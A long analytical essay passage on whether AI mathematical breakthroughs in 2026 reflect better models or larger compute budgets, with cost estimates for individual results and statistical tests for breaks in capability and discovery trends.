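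The difference between Astra and ProofCouncil doesn't measure the effect of compute alone. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five models that the harness could call, including two from Anthropic and one from Google. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against crediting the harness with the whole difference, because the tools also differed. It also warns against combining the second and third batches, because the problems and the marking changed.

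With those reservations, both batches suggest that the cost of solving a problem varies widely. Spending about 30 times as much raised the share of problems solved from four-ninths to six-ninths in the second batch, and spending about 52 times as much raised it from 70 to 90 percent in the third. In the bell-curve formula, these gains correspond to spreads of about 2.6 and 2.3 orders of magnitude, around twice the figure from Ord's rule. One more or one fewer solution would change either estimate considerably, and a more efficient harness would lower both.

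Spending on compute also doesn't include the work of checking answers. The organisers needed 30 experts to check 39 answers in the second batch, with at least two referees per answer. They found that AI systems often wrote out the routine steps in detail and skipped over the hardest ones. In the third batch, wrong answers could lose marks, so leaving a problem blank could score better than answering it wrongly.

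### What problems with known answers leave out

A problem with a known answer can be solved, so a system that fails on it either lacked the ability or ran out of budget. Benchmarks of such problems are therefore good for comparing models and for measuring how quickly scores rise with compute.

They also leave out the problems most likely to be expensive. First Proof accepted only problems that a person had already solved in a few pages. Proofs of open problems can be much longer, and one of OpenAI's October proofs ran to 199 pages. A benchmark of short proofs will therefore tend to have a lower median cost and a narrower range of costs than a list of open problems.

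When a problem's answer is known, similar results may also have been published. On First Proof's second problem, all the systems followed the outline of a recent paper by the mathematician who had contributed the problem, and some copied its notation without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI did best when a problem resembled published work. Some open problems can also be solved by adapting published work, but others remain open because mathematicians have already tried the obvious variations. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) argues more generally that conventional tests of knowledge can't show whether AI can make progress on questions that experts have not resolved.

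Some open problems may be unsolvable as posed because the object they require does not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that this is true of 10 to 40 percent of the problems in Epoch AI's other collection of open problems. If so, even a perfect system would level off at 60 to 90 percent. The Erdős list mostly avoids this difficulty because either a proof or a disproof counts as a solution.

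OpenAI's October release shows how much the spread matters when a forecaster moves from benchmarks to open problems. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the average result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If OpenAI spent the same on each of the 4,000 problems on its list, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million. The model fully solved about 6 percent of those problems.

With a spread of 1.2 orders of magnitude, as Ord's rule implies, solving half of the list would take about 70 times the budget, or $7,000 to $70,000 per problem. With a spread of 2.5 orders, close to the First Proof estimates, it would take about 8,000 times the budget, or $800,000 to $8 million per problem. Spending these amounts on every problem on the list could cost from $28 million to $32 billion in total.

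Both calculations assume that enough compute would solve every problem on the list. If no amount of compute would solve 40 percent of them, solving half the list would take about 500 times the budget with the narrower spread and about 450,000 times with the wider one.

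## Whether better models or larger budgets produced the results of 2026

Five results from 2026 involve several models and budgets from about $100 to several million dollars. An older model given the same money should have solved many of the same problems if larger budgets made the difference, but few if better models did.

| Result | Model | Compute | What people did | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
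| Unit distance problem, May | Unreleased OpenAI model | $100 (estimated) | Mathematicians rewrote the proof | No published count |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Claude Fable 5 | No published figure | Alpöge put the problem to the model | No published count |
| Ten results, August | Internal version of Astra | $2,000 for all ten (published) | Staff chose the problems and wrote the papers with the model | Other major problems, no published count |
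| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September | Newer internal OpenAI model | 130 billion output tokens (published), $6.5 million (estimated) | Staff moved agents between problems and passed on findings | The other open Millennium Prize Problems |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Internal Claude models | No published figure, at least $8,500 (estimated) | Alpöge guided the work for about six weeks | An attempt in August, 31 million tokens (published) |

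The dollar estimates use $50 per million output tokens, the public price of GPT-6 Astra. None of the figures includes the cost of training the model.

### Two cheap counterexamples

The unit distance and Jacobian results each disproved a conjecture by constructing a counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial functions that move the points of a space around. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, shows whether another function can undo the move near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function undoes the move across the whole space. Claude Fable's counterexample is in three dimensions. Anyone with algebra software can check it by computing the determinant and confirming that two different points land on the same spot.

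Nothing suggests that the Jacobian result needed a large project. In a post reproduced by thezvi, Ananjan Nandi joked that the summer's results began with "one guy bullying his Claude during the World Cup final", apparently referring to Alpöge.

OpenAI found the counterexample in the unit distance problem while evaluating an unreleased model, and Rybin estimates that it cost only $100. GPT-5.5, an older model, later reached the same result when people steered it, so the newer model's advantage was finding the approach by itself. Specialized mathematical software doesn't seem to explain the difference, since TensorFeed lists none. Critics quoted by Improve the News object that mathematicians had to extract the proof from a long, messy transcript and that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts failed.

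### Half of the August results in a day

Alpöge used Claude Fable, a model that was already available, to reproduce five of the August results, numbers four to eight on OpenAI's list. They come from operator algebras, circuit complexity, quantum games, lattice cryptography and the geometry of convex bodies. Alpöge thought the two models had found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, so it is unlikely that Fable was repeating OpenAI's proofs.

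Fable and Sol both also solved the third problem on the list in their ordinary chat interfaces, by proving that non-sofic groups exist. These are infinite groups that finite groups cannot closely approximate. Older models had therefore solved at least six of the ten problems.

The simplest explanation is that nobody had asked the models to solve these problems. If so, a graph of solutions by date would show a jump in August because people tried more problems, not because of a better model or a larger budget.

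However, Alpöge started from a filtered list. OpenAI had tried an unknown number of problems and published a selection of those that Astra solved. Fable would probably have solved a much smaller share of all the problems OpenAI tried. Alpöge's post also doesn't give the cost of his runs, so Fable may have needed more than Astra's average of $200 per problem.

The bell-curve formula gives an estimate of how large a gap between the models would explain the result. Suppose that Astra solved 6 percent of the problems OpenAI tried in August, the share that a newer model fully solved in October, and that solving costs have a spread of two orders of magnitude. A model that needed 4.5 times as much compute for every problem would then solve 3 percent on the same budget, half as many. On these assumptions, Astra was a modest improvement on Fable, much less than the tenfold or hundredfold drop in cost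 that Brown expects from each new model. The gap would be wider if Fable's runs cost more than Astra's.

An older model had made little progress on at least one of the problems. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the quantum games result in 2016, tried GPT-5.5 on the problem about a month before OpenAI's announcement. Fable then solved it in August. Yuen doesn't say how much compute he used, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better models mattered too.

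### What the missing failures hide

In August Brown said that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved any Millennium Prize Problem. He added that the company "didn't spend a lot on each problem" and could use much more inference compute. Sichu Lu replied that a record of everything that went wrong would probably be more useful to mathematics than the successes.

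The ten successes are compatible with almost any success rate if the number of failures is unknown. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 on every problem and the spread of solving costs is again two orders of magnitude. Ten solutions would then imply a median solving cost of about $2 if the company tried 12 problems, and about $9 million if it tried 1,000.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the number of problems it tried in October, but we can't apply that number to August, when both the model and the list of problems were different.

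A count of failures would still not separate the effect of the model from that of the budget. To do that, OpenAI would need to run an older model on the same problems with the same prompt and budget. Mowshowitz thinks it would have been more responsible to give Sol the ten August problems with a similar budget, and suspects that OpenAI didn't because the result would have made worse marketing. At $200 per problem, the test would have cost only about $2,000.

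A fair test would also include the problems that Astra failed to solve. If Sol attempted only problems that Astra had solved, it could not outperform Astra. Each model should have several attempts, because a model that solves a problem half the time can easily fail a single attempt by chance.

Control runs would be much more expensive in laboratory science, because two models may propose different experiments and researchers would have to carry out both sets. This will make it even harder to tell whether a discovery in biology or chemistry came from a better model or from more spending.

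### What Navier–Stokes cost

Published estimates for Navier–Stokes range from "millions of dollars" to $15 million, mainly because they cover different work. Willison (2026) calculated $15 million for all the problems in the round together, while the $6.5 million in the table covers only Navier–Stokes.

The lower figures come from OpenAI. According to Axios, its executives were describing Navier–Stokes alone. Quanta Magazine reports Sébastien Bubeck's estimate of several million dollars right after the number of messages agents sent on all the problems, so the estimate may cover the whole round.

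These estimates are compatible. If "several million" means $3 million to $7 million and covers only Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's cost was $23 to $54 per million output tokens. If it covers the whole round, the cost was $10 to $23. Either range is plausible, because Astra's public price presumably includes a profit margin, while the unreleased model may cost more to run than Astra.

Token-based estimates also leave out some of the work. They count only what the agents wrote, although companies usually charge for what a model reads as well. The Navier–Stokes agents had to read the 2.7 million messages they sent one another. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

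None of this changes the comparison with August much. If the true cost was three times $6.5 million, or a third of it, the gap would be about 4 or 5 orders of magnitude instead of about 4.5.

### A new model and a larger budget together

The Navier–Stokes effort had a far larger budget than the August problems, but it also used a new model, which had been in training since 28 August. OpenAI described a "step change" in the model's performance and switched to a further-trained version partway through the run.

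Two experiments would help to separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger budget. Giving Astra 130 billion tokens to work on Navier–Stokes, for $6.5 million at the public price, would show whether a larger budget alone was enough. Giving the new model a $200 budget would show whether it needed a larger one. OpenAI has not published either experiment.

Brown's estimates seem inconsistent about whether the model or the budget mattered more. If each new model cuts costs by one or two orders of magnitude, most of the improvement came from the budget, which grew by 4.5 orders. But he calls the model the main reason and gives the use of many agents less than 10 percent of the credit. Both estimates could be right if Astra had almost no chance of solving Navier–Stokes on any budget, and the result would then support the jump-per-model account.

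Other results from the same family of models give some idea of how much the budget mattered. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results released in October to an "internal frontier model" and links that phrase to its Navier–Stokes announcement. The October results cost roughly $100 to $1,000 each on average.

Solving a problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, probably cost much more than that. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to show that such a fluid can reach infinite speed without an outside force. OpenAI hasn't said how many tokens the agents used, but the Navier–Stokes run gives a rough rate. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 148,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, the Euler agents wrote about 740 million tokens, which would cost $37,000 at Astra's public price. The true figure may be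 higher, because some of the Navier–Stokes agents probably joined late, which would make the hourly rate higher.

Models from the same family solved some problems for a few hundred dollars, one for tens of thousands and one for millions. The gradual account predicts such a wide range of costs. But OpenAI may have spent more than it needed to on the two expensive problems, since it has not reported trying either with a smaller budget.

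The larger budget also came with more human help. After seeing the Euler solution, OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize Problems and gave those agents the Euler solution. OpenAI used another 170 billion tokens, worth $8.5 million at Astra's price, elsewhere in the round without solving any other Millennium Prize Problem.

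OpenAI also benefited from other people's ideas. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite, by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and the rival team of Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge both relied heavily on this method.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, mainly with the older model Sol. Buckmaster said progress was slow for most of that time. They had a breakthrough on 15 August and, a week later, a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. An older model could therefore help two experts reach an important result, although nobody knows what it could have done without them.

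OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. Willison wondered whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead a company to spend millions of dollars looking for it. OpenAI says it did not look at Buckmaster and Alpöge's work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

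### A proof without an outside force

OpenAI had shown that a fluid with friction can reach infinite speed while a smooth outside force acts on it, but its theorem left open the case without a force. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, proving that this can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Their theorem would also have settled the prize question, because the official statement allows the force to be zero.

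They relied heavily on AI but had advantages that OpenAI's agents lacked in September. They had worked on the subject for more than a year, and OpenAI had already published its Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs.

Their compute bill is unpublished, so their proof doesn't show whether OpenAI had to spend millions. If the bill was much smaller than OpenAI's, expert guidance and earlier proofs may be able to replace a great deal of inference compute. If it was as large, proving the harder theorem may have required a similar budget even with that help.

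### The Riemann hypothesis in August and November

Of the five results, only the one on the Riemann hypothesis has a published failed attempt that includes a token count. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of those zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

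Claude used 31 million tokens and 60 sub-agents over several days of work on the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis*. At Astra's price, that many output tokens would cost about $1,550. The hypothesis was no closer to being solved, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. OpenAI's new model also failed to prove it in September, when the company tried the model on all the open Millennium Prize Problems.

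Alpöge and Claude had a proof by 16 November. djbinder notes that Alpöge used internal Claude models, but it is unclear how much better these were than the August version. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used.

The length of the proof gives a rough minimum for the compute used to produce it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files of Lean. If an average line contains ten tokens, writing out the 17 million lines once takes 170 million tokens, or $8,500 at Astra's price. The proof is more than five times as long as everything Claude wrote in August. The minimum would be lower if a simple program generated some of the files. But finding the proof and fixing its errors probably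 took far more compute than writing it out.

Claude also had new ideas to build on. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of Alpöge's announcement and describes his timeline, which begins with an argument OpenAI published on 6 October. Alpöge says he brought together two quite different ideas and guided Claude to the right setting for them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

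Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He says Alpöge guided the work for months, but the timeline covers about six weeks. Either way, the November effort had far more expert help than the August one. The model, the available ideas and probably the budget had also changed, so the two attempts don't show which change made the proof possible.

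### Better algorithms

A better model doesn't necessarily take more compute to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thinks progress could speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much.

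The models behind the mathematical results may be exceptions. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out that Mythos and Fable used more training compute. If they did, Fable's success in July and August may be due more to training compute than Anthropic's statement suggests.

Kaplan's claim is evidence against the idea that progress depends only on compute spending. Two companies could spend the same amount on training and get very different models. But the gradual account is mainly about inference compute, and even if Kaplan is right, a finished model could still solve more problems with a larger budget.

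*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Epoch AI defines this progress by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later.

This can be converted into a rough reduction in inference compute using MIRI's estimate that one order of magnitude of training compute is equivalent to about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute. If a developer kept training compute constant and used the better algorithms to improve the model, the inference compute needed for a given problem would fall about twelvefold in a year, or about 3.5-fold in the six months from May to November.

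That is much less than the drop per model that Brown suggested for the unit distance problem. Progress in mathematics may have been faster than average, or developers may also have increased training compute. MIRI's estimate comes from benchmarks and may not hold for research problems.

Algorithmic progress is also hard to separate from growth in compute, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Experiments suggest it was about six times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of roughly 10¹⁵ calculations, and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the larger runs that researchers introduced it for in 2017 gives a factor of about 91.

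Much of the apparent gain from a better algorithm may therefore depend on using it with more compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this only slightly distorts AI companies' own estimates, because he guesses that they measure progress every few months. He wants them to publish the data needed to check.

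## Whether capability trends and counts of discoveries show a break

Single results can't show whether AI progress changed pace in 2026, because the model, the budget and the human help usually changed together. Long series of measurements partly avoid this problem. If AI passed a threshold, scores on capability tests and counts of discoveries people make with AI should both change slope at some date.

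### How to test for a break

The usual test for a break compares how well the data fit a single straight line with how well they fit two straight lines that meet at some date and whose slopes can differ. The two lines always fit at least as well, since a single line is the case where their slopes are equal. A break is credible only if the two lines improve the fit by more than their extra flexibility would produce by chance.

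A common yardstick, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds a penalty for every quantity the forecaster has to estimate:

BIC = *n* ln(*S*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of data points, *S* is the sum of the squared errors and *k* is the number of estimated quantities. The description with the lower score is preferred. A single line has two estimated quantities, a starting level and a slope. A pair of joined lines has four, because it adds a second slope and the date of the break. With 20 data points, the pair scores lower only if it cuts the squared error by at least 26 percent. With ten points the cut must be at least 37 percent, so a real break can easily go undetected in a short series.

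A tougher test is to hide the newest data, fit trends with and without a break to the rest, and see which comes closer to the hidden points. The extra flexibility of a trend with a break is then no longer an automatic advantage, because a line that bends to follow random noise predicts badly.

Whether capability trends and counts of discoveries show a break depends on the scale used to plot them. A quantity that doubles every seven months curves upwards on a linear axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one, so the same data can show a break on the first but not the second.

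### Reasoning models and a faster trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied the prediction test to four measures of AI ability. Two were Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. The other two were an index of mathematics benchmarks and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and scored their predictions for the next six months, then repeated this, adding one observation each time.

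Progress sped up on all the measures except WeirdML. Two separate lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The result held up when Epoch AI prepared the data in different ways. One version spread each improvement evenly over the days between releases, so that companies couldn't seem to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

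The exact shape of the trend is less certain, because several smoothly accelerating curves predicted any single measure about as well as the two lines did. Epoch AI therefore could not determine a growth rate. The cause is also unclear. In the same few months, companies began to use more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from results a computer can check. The higher starting level looks like a jump from a new kind of model, but part of it may come from using more compute for each answer.

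One possible reason WeirdML shows no speed-up is that it limits compute, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, and bars outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Another is that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

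This break came in 2024, and Epoch AI published its analysis in April 2026, before the summer's mathematical results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked for a second break that spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos. On Anthropic's index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders rescaled Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's index and found Mythos on the existing trend, but that result depended on the conversion. A single model can't establish a new trend, and Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use.

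### An S-curve with its middle in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* The curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest and begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. If they were right, progress had already reached its top speed by then, and a plateau might follow.

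Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But they chose the S-curve to minimise that error, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a 20 percent miss the same weight whether the horizon is seconds or hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it, and said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

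Only three of the 15 models (Grok-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max) came out after the supposed inflection point, so the curve's evidence of a slowdown comes entirely from those three.

The next models provided a quick test. If a symmetric S-curve starts at zero, its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed inflection point. A curve that passes close to GPT-5 must therefore have a ceiling below about four and a half hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on 20 February, about two weeks after the paper appeared. Todd gives that model's horizon as 14 hours, about three times the ceiling.

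The comparison is rough. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks in January, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the other 26. Still, Opus 4.6 would fall under the ceiling only if these uncertainties added up to a threefold error.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model that multiplies two S-curves. The curve for the underlying language model passes its inflection point in November 2024, and the curve for gains from reasoning passes its own in June 2026. New techniques can therefore keep total progress looking exponential for a while, with each taking over as the last one flattens. The total levels off unless another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrives.

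The Opus 4.6 result doesn't refute this second model, because the model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026. METR's tasks can't settle the matter now either, because METR warned in May, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The mathematical results since July are hard to reconcile with a general plateau in AI ability, but they don't measure the length of the software tasks that AI can finish.

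### Why an early fit can put the bend almost anywhere

The standard S-curve, the logistic, has the formula

Height = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date of the inflection point and *k* sets the early growth rate. Long before *t*₀ the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part nearly unchanged, so early data can't determine either number separately.

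The percentage by which the S-curve falls below its initial exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 10 percent of its ceiling, it is 10 percent below the exponential, and at 1 percent, it is 1 percent below. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical measure that stands at two hours today and initially doubled every seven months.

| Ceiling | Gap below the exponential today | Time until the inflection point |
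|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 10% | 22 months |
| 200 hours | 1% | 46 months |
| 2,000 hours | 0.1% | 70 months |

Telling the first row from the other two would require measuring the horizon to within a few percent. METR's margins of error are far wider, so all three curves would fit, even though their inflection points are up to four years apart. METR says it did not fit a logistic curve because small changes in the data would produce "wildly different asymptotes".

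In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander concedes that no process can grow forever, but he thinks forecasters often predict the slowdown too early. According to a summary on the blog Random Chaos, he suggests assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it already has when nobody understands the process well enough to predict its slowdown. For a seven-year-old trend, the summary gives a 22 percent chance of a stall within two years. That figure is right if seven years is the median remaining lifetime, but the same kind of distribution gives nearly 40 percent if seven years is the mean.

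### Software flaws, theorems and algorithms

Besides testing what models could do, researchers can count the discoveries people have made with them. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR gathered every public series of discoveries they could find and looked for a change of slope, with January 2026 as the likely date. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

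The clearest change was in software security. The table shows METR's counts of the vulnerabilities that four projects published in 2025 and in part of 2026. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a library for encrypting it.

| Project | 2025 | 2026, to date shown | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share with an AI credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
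| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1% |

These changes are so large that no formal test is needed, but the finds credited to AI don't fully account for them. Without those finds, cURL's annual rate would still be almost five times that of 2025. Some people may have used AI without mentioning it, and others may have searched harder because they feared what attackers would find with AI.

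Many of the new flaws are minor. cURL rated 12 of its 15 AI-credited vulnerabilities as low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck counted 10 percent more flaws that attackers had exploited in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of published vulnerabilities rose 45 percent. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the gap may narrow.

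In mathematics, METR found signs of a speed-up but no reliable way to measure it. One of its better series is a list of 100 open problems that the mathematician Ben Green has circulated since 2018. Mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, they or AI had settled two more and half of a third, or three in seven and a half months if the half counts as a whole. At the old rate, the chance of three or more in that period would be about 11 percent, so the list alone is weak evidence of a break. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no speed-up. Its last four solutions came in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024, and none were credited to AI.

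Records of improvements to algorithms showed no clear change either. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo rating points a year since 2013, measured on fixed hardware, with no recent acceleration. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made it 0.6 percent faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation problems such as scheduling, became 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR used to test agents in July, AI had made five credited contributions, which account for a small share of a roughly 700-fold improvement since 2019.

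METR found this last group puzzling. In January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost. If such improvements are that easy, the public records should have started to be broken more often.

Almost nothing in the note concerns the laboratory sciences. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers posted to the preprint server arXiv and found little sign of a general speed-up by June. The number of AI papers had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other categories had grown only slightly faster than before. Individual fields can differ from this average. METR counted 743 new combinatorics papers in July, about double the 377 in January. Both counts are poor measures of discovery, because AI also makes it easier to write papers that contain none.

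### Why some fields sped up and others didn't

METR offers four possible explanations without choosing between them. The simplest is that people spend more on inference in some fields than in others. For example, Anthropic pledged up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing security flaws, about 450 times what Epoch AI spent trying to solve its 68 Erdős problems. This explanation supports Depue's claim that fields advance in the order in which people pay for compute.

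Spending can't fully explain the differences between fields, though. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek observed that people had spent a great many tokens on the NanoGPT speedrun with little result. METR's second explanation is that AI may be better at some kinds of discovery, either because developers trained it more for them or because of the nature of the problems. These fields don't differ in how easily results can be checked, since a computer can measure a chess program's strength as readily as it can confirm a security hole.

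The series also count different things. Every new flaw adds one to a project's total, however minor, while a new record has to beat all earlier work, including decades of human effort in some cases. If AI finds many easy improvements and few hard ones, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, the number of flaws will rise sharply while the records barely change.

The third explanation is secrecy. AI companies profit from keeping better algorithms to themselves, and a few disclosures suggest that they have some. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one important calculation by 23 percent, which cut its Gemini models' training time by 1 percent. OpenAI said its model Sol had helped make generating tokens more than 15 percent more efficient. Neither improvement would appear in METR's public series.

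Some of the data may be too poor to show a break. Mathematics is the best example, and more mathematical results have appeared since August.

### Mathematics since August

When METR published its note, AI had solved none of the problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, none of the Millennium Prize Problems, and one of the 18 problems on Stephen Smale's 1998 list, the Jacobian conjecture. The Navier–Stokes solution in September resolved a problem on both the Millennium and Smale lists, and the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November resolved one that is on all three.

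Smale's list of problems now shows a clear break. Mathematicians solved four of them in the 27 years to 2025. Three more were solved in 2026, all with AI: the Jacobian conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. At the old rate of about one every seven years, the chance of three or more in one year would be about one in 2,000.

That calculation treats the solutions as independent, which they weren't. AI companies deliberately targeted the most famous problems, and OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize Problem in September. The change of pace on these lists therefore partly reflects a change in how much people spent on them. Eighteen famous problems are also a poor sample of open problems in general.

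OpenAI's October release is much broader. Leech and colleagues report that it includes apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-made ranking of mathematics problems. Only 78 of its 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement in some other way, so the speed-up is no longer limited to searching for one surprising object, as it was in the unit distance and Jacobian results.

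### Counting Erdős problems

The longest regularly updated list is the database of Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom started in 2023. In August 2026 it had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, Bloom's site changed 111 problems from open to solved, or between five and six a month.

The pace then more than doubled. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks each change in the database. Its monthly totals for October 2025 to September 2026 add up to 171 problems newly marked as solved, about 14 a month.

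But the pace fell over those 12 months, with quarterly totals of 52, 44, 44 and 31, while the models improved greatly. One possible reason is that people solved the easiest problems first, as Bloom's remarks suggest. He and Adamczewski write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A count that weights these problems the same as the unit distance problem can fall even as the results become more important.

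The dates can also mislead. Bloom warns on his site that a problem's status may change weeks or decades after someone found the solution. On Christmas Day 2025, two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced what they believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 problems with Gemini, which solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, Quanta Magazine reports. All 13 would justify updating the database, but only four were new discoveries.

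METR tried to avoid this problem by dating each solution by the year of the paper that contains it. The reconstructed series rises in 2026, with a surge of solutions credited to AI, but it also rises in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain. METR calls the series very weak evidence.

The list also keeps changing. In the period Willems covers, the share of solved problems rose from 35.5 to 47.2 percent, but the number of unsolved problems also rose slightly, from 640 to 645, because Bloom's database grew by 229 problems. Of these, 54 were already solved when added. Counting only the unsolved problems would therefore miss any effect of AI.

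The most striking gap is in October. Willems recorded no status changes in the first 17 days of the month, although OpenAI's release on the 6th included solutions to many important Erdős problems. Of the 68 problems on Adamczewski and Bloom's short, hand-checked list, 17 were solved in under three months, many of them in that release. The large database showed nothing unusual, probably because it had not yet been updated.

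### A list fixed in advance

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao explained why announcements make poor data. Companies report successes but not failures, and often don't say what they spent or how much people helped. It is also unclear how much of a solution already existed in the model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because the failed attempts aren't reported.

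In October, OpenAI reported how many problems it had tried, but it chose the problems itself. About 9 percent of them yielded a full or partial result, which Leech and colleagues compare with a 45 percent success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate most likely fell because OpenAI tried a different set of problems, not because its model got worse, so a graph of the company's success rate over time would be meaningless.

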